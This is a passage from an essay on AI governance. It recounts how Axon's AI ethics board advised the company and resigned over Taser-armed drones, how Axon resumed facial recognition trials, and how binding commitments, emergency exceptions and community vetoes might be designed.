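Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could only advise, but Axon sometimes followed its advice. After the board's first report in 2019, Axon agreed not to go ahead with facial recognition on its cameras, according to *Axon AI Ethics Board*, a page by the Policing Project, the New York University centre that supported the board. Board members also said their advice led Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

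In spring 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. A few weeks later, after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much broader plan to station such drones in schools and other public places, along with cameras that streamed live video. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board had spent more than a year on the drone project but had never considered using the drones against mass shootings.

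Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June 2022. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had accepted an advisory role and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that the company had broken its commitment to consult them. On the same day, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company was pausing its Taser drone project. Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, quotes him as saying the drone announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation" and that it was unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. In a fuller statement in Police Magazine, Smith conceded that the company had moved quickly and called the drone "an idea, not a product".

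These resignations had more immediate effect than Access Now's, probably because three quarters of the board left at once while the plan was national news. But the pause did not end the project. By April 2023, Axon was again saying it hoped to explore armed robots, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots. In September, it told The Markup that it was still studying the idea and had nothing for sale.

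Axon also replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which examines "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it and that the old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website. When the nine members resigned, they also gave up their access to information about products Axon was still planning, which they had used to warn the public and legislators.

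The 2019 decision on facial recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025, Axon began a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada, in which software searched body camera footage for about 7,000 people on watch lists. About 50 officers took part, and Sentinel Colorado reported that they would not see matches during their shifts because others would analyse the results later. Axon argued in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) that the technology had become much more accurate, that a person would check every match, and that the new council had contributed to the plans.

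Better technology can justify reversing an old decision, but Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, wanted Axon to publish its evaluations first. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day the police announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the commissioner warned that the police had no approval, and the police replied that they only had to submit the assessment.

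A more precise commitment in 2019 might have prevented some of this argument. Axon could have promised not to resume until a published test on moving people in poor light showed error rates below an agreed limit for every skin tone. Friedman and Smith could then have argued about the test's results. Instead, Axon decided alone when the technology was ready.

### Delay and vetoes

Commitments that bind a company can also delay urgent fixes. Suppose the hospital's supplier discovers that its chatbot sometimes recommends ten times the right dose, and has a fix ready that evening. If every new version must first pass a patients' test of whether families can understand the discharge leaflets, and the fixed version fails, patients remain exposed to overdoses while the supplier rewrites the leaflets. Pausing the chatbot can be dangerous too, if it also warns nurses about harmful combinations of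 drugs.

A supplier's commitments to run participants' tests also accumulate. If participants contribute ten tests a month and each needs half an hour of human scoring, the supplier will have 240 tests after two years. Scoring them all once takes 120 hours, so a supplier that updates its software weekly and reruns every test would need three full-time scorers. Automated scoring and expiry dates for tests would reduce the work, but someone would have to decide which tests to drop.

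An exception for emergencies is the obvious remedy, but a careless one can undo the rule. Detroit's 2021 ordinance, for example, requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. But it also lets the police go ahead without approval in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves, and moves the approval process into closed session. Petty warned that repeated extensions could cancel the policy. A safer exception would let the supplier release a fix for a serious danger at once, but require it to publish the reason and pass the skipped test within, say, two weeks.

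Companies can also exaggerate the urgency. Smith justified the drone announcement by pointing out that police in Uvalde had taken more than an hour to confront the gunman. Friedman agreed that school shootings were a crisis, but noted that the drones were a couple of years away even on Axon's best timetable. A few weeks of consultation would have added very little delay.

How much to worry about unelected vetoes depends on who makes the final decision. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, made up of nine volunteers, reviews surveillance technology before the city can acquire it. The elected council makes the final decision, but it must first consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. In practice, the commission has had too little power to obstruct much. It had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office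 of withholding documents the commission had requested.

Mushkani's vouchers come closer to a real veto, because a community organisation could have a service paused without any elected body agreeing. In the waterfront example, this power is limited because the pause ends once the model passes the participants' own test. A hospital could limit it further by letting a pause lapse after a week unless its board or a regulator confirmed it. A duty to answer requests gives nobody a veto and is much less burdensome. If each reply took half an hour, the hospital could answer 50 requests with reasons in 25 hours of staff time.
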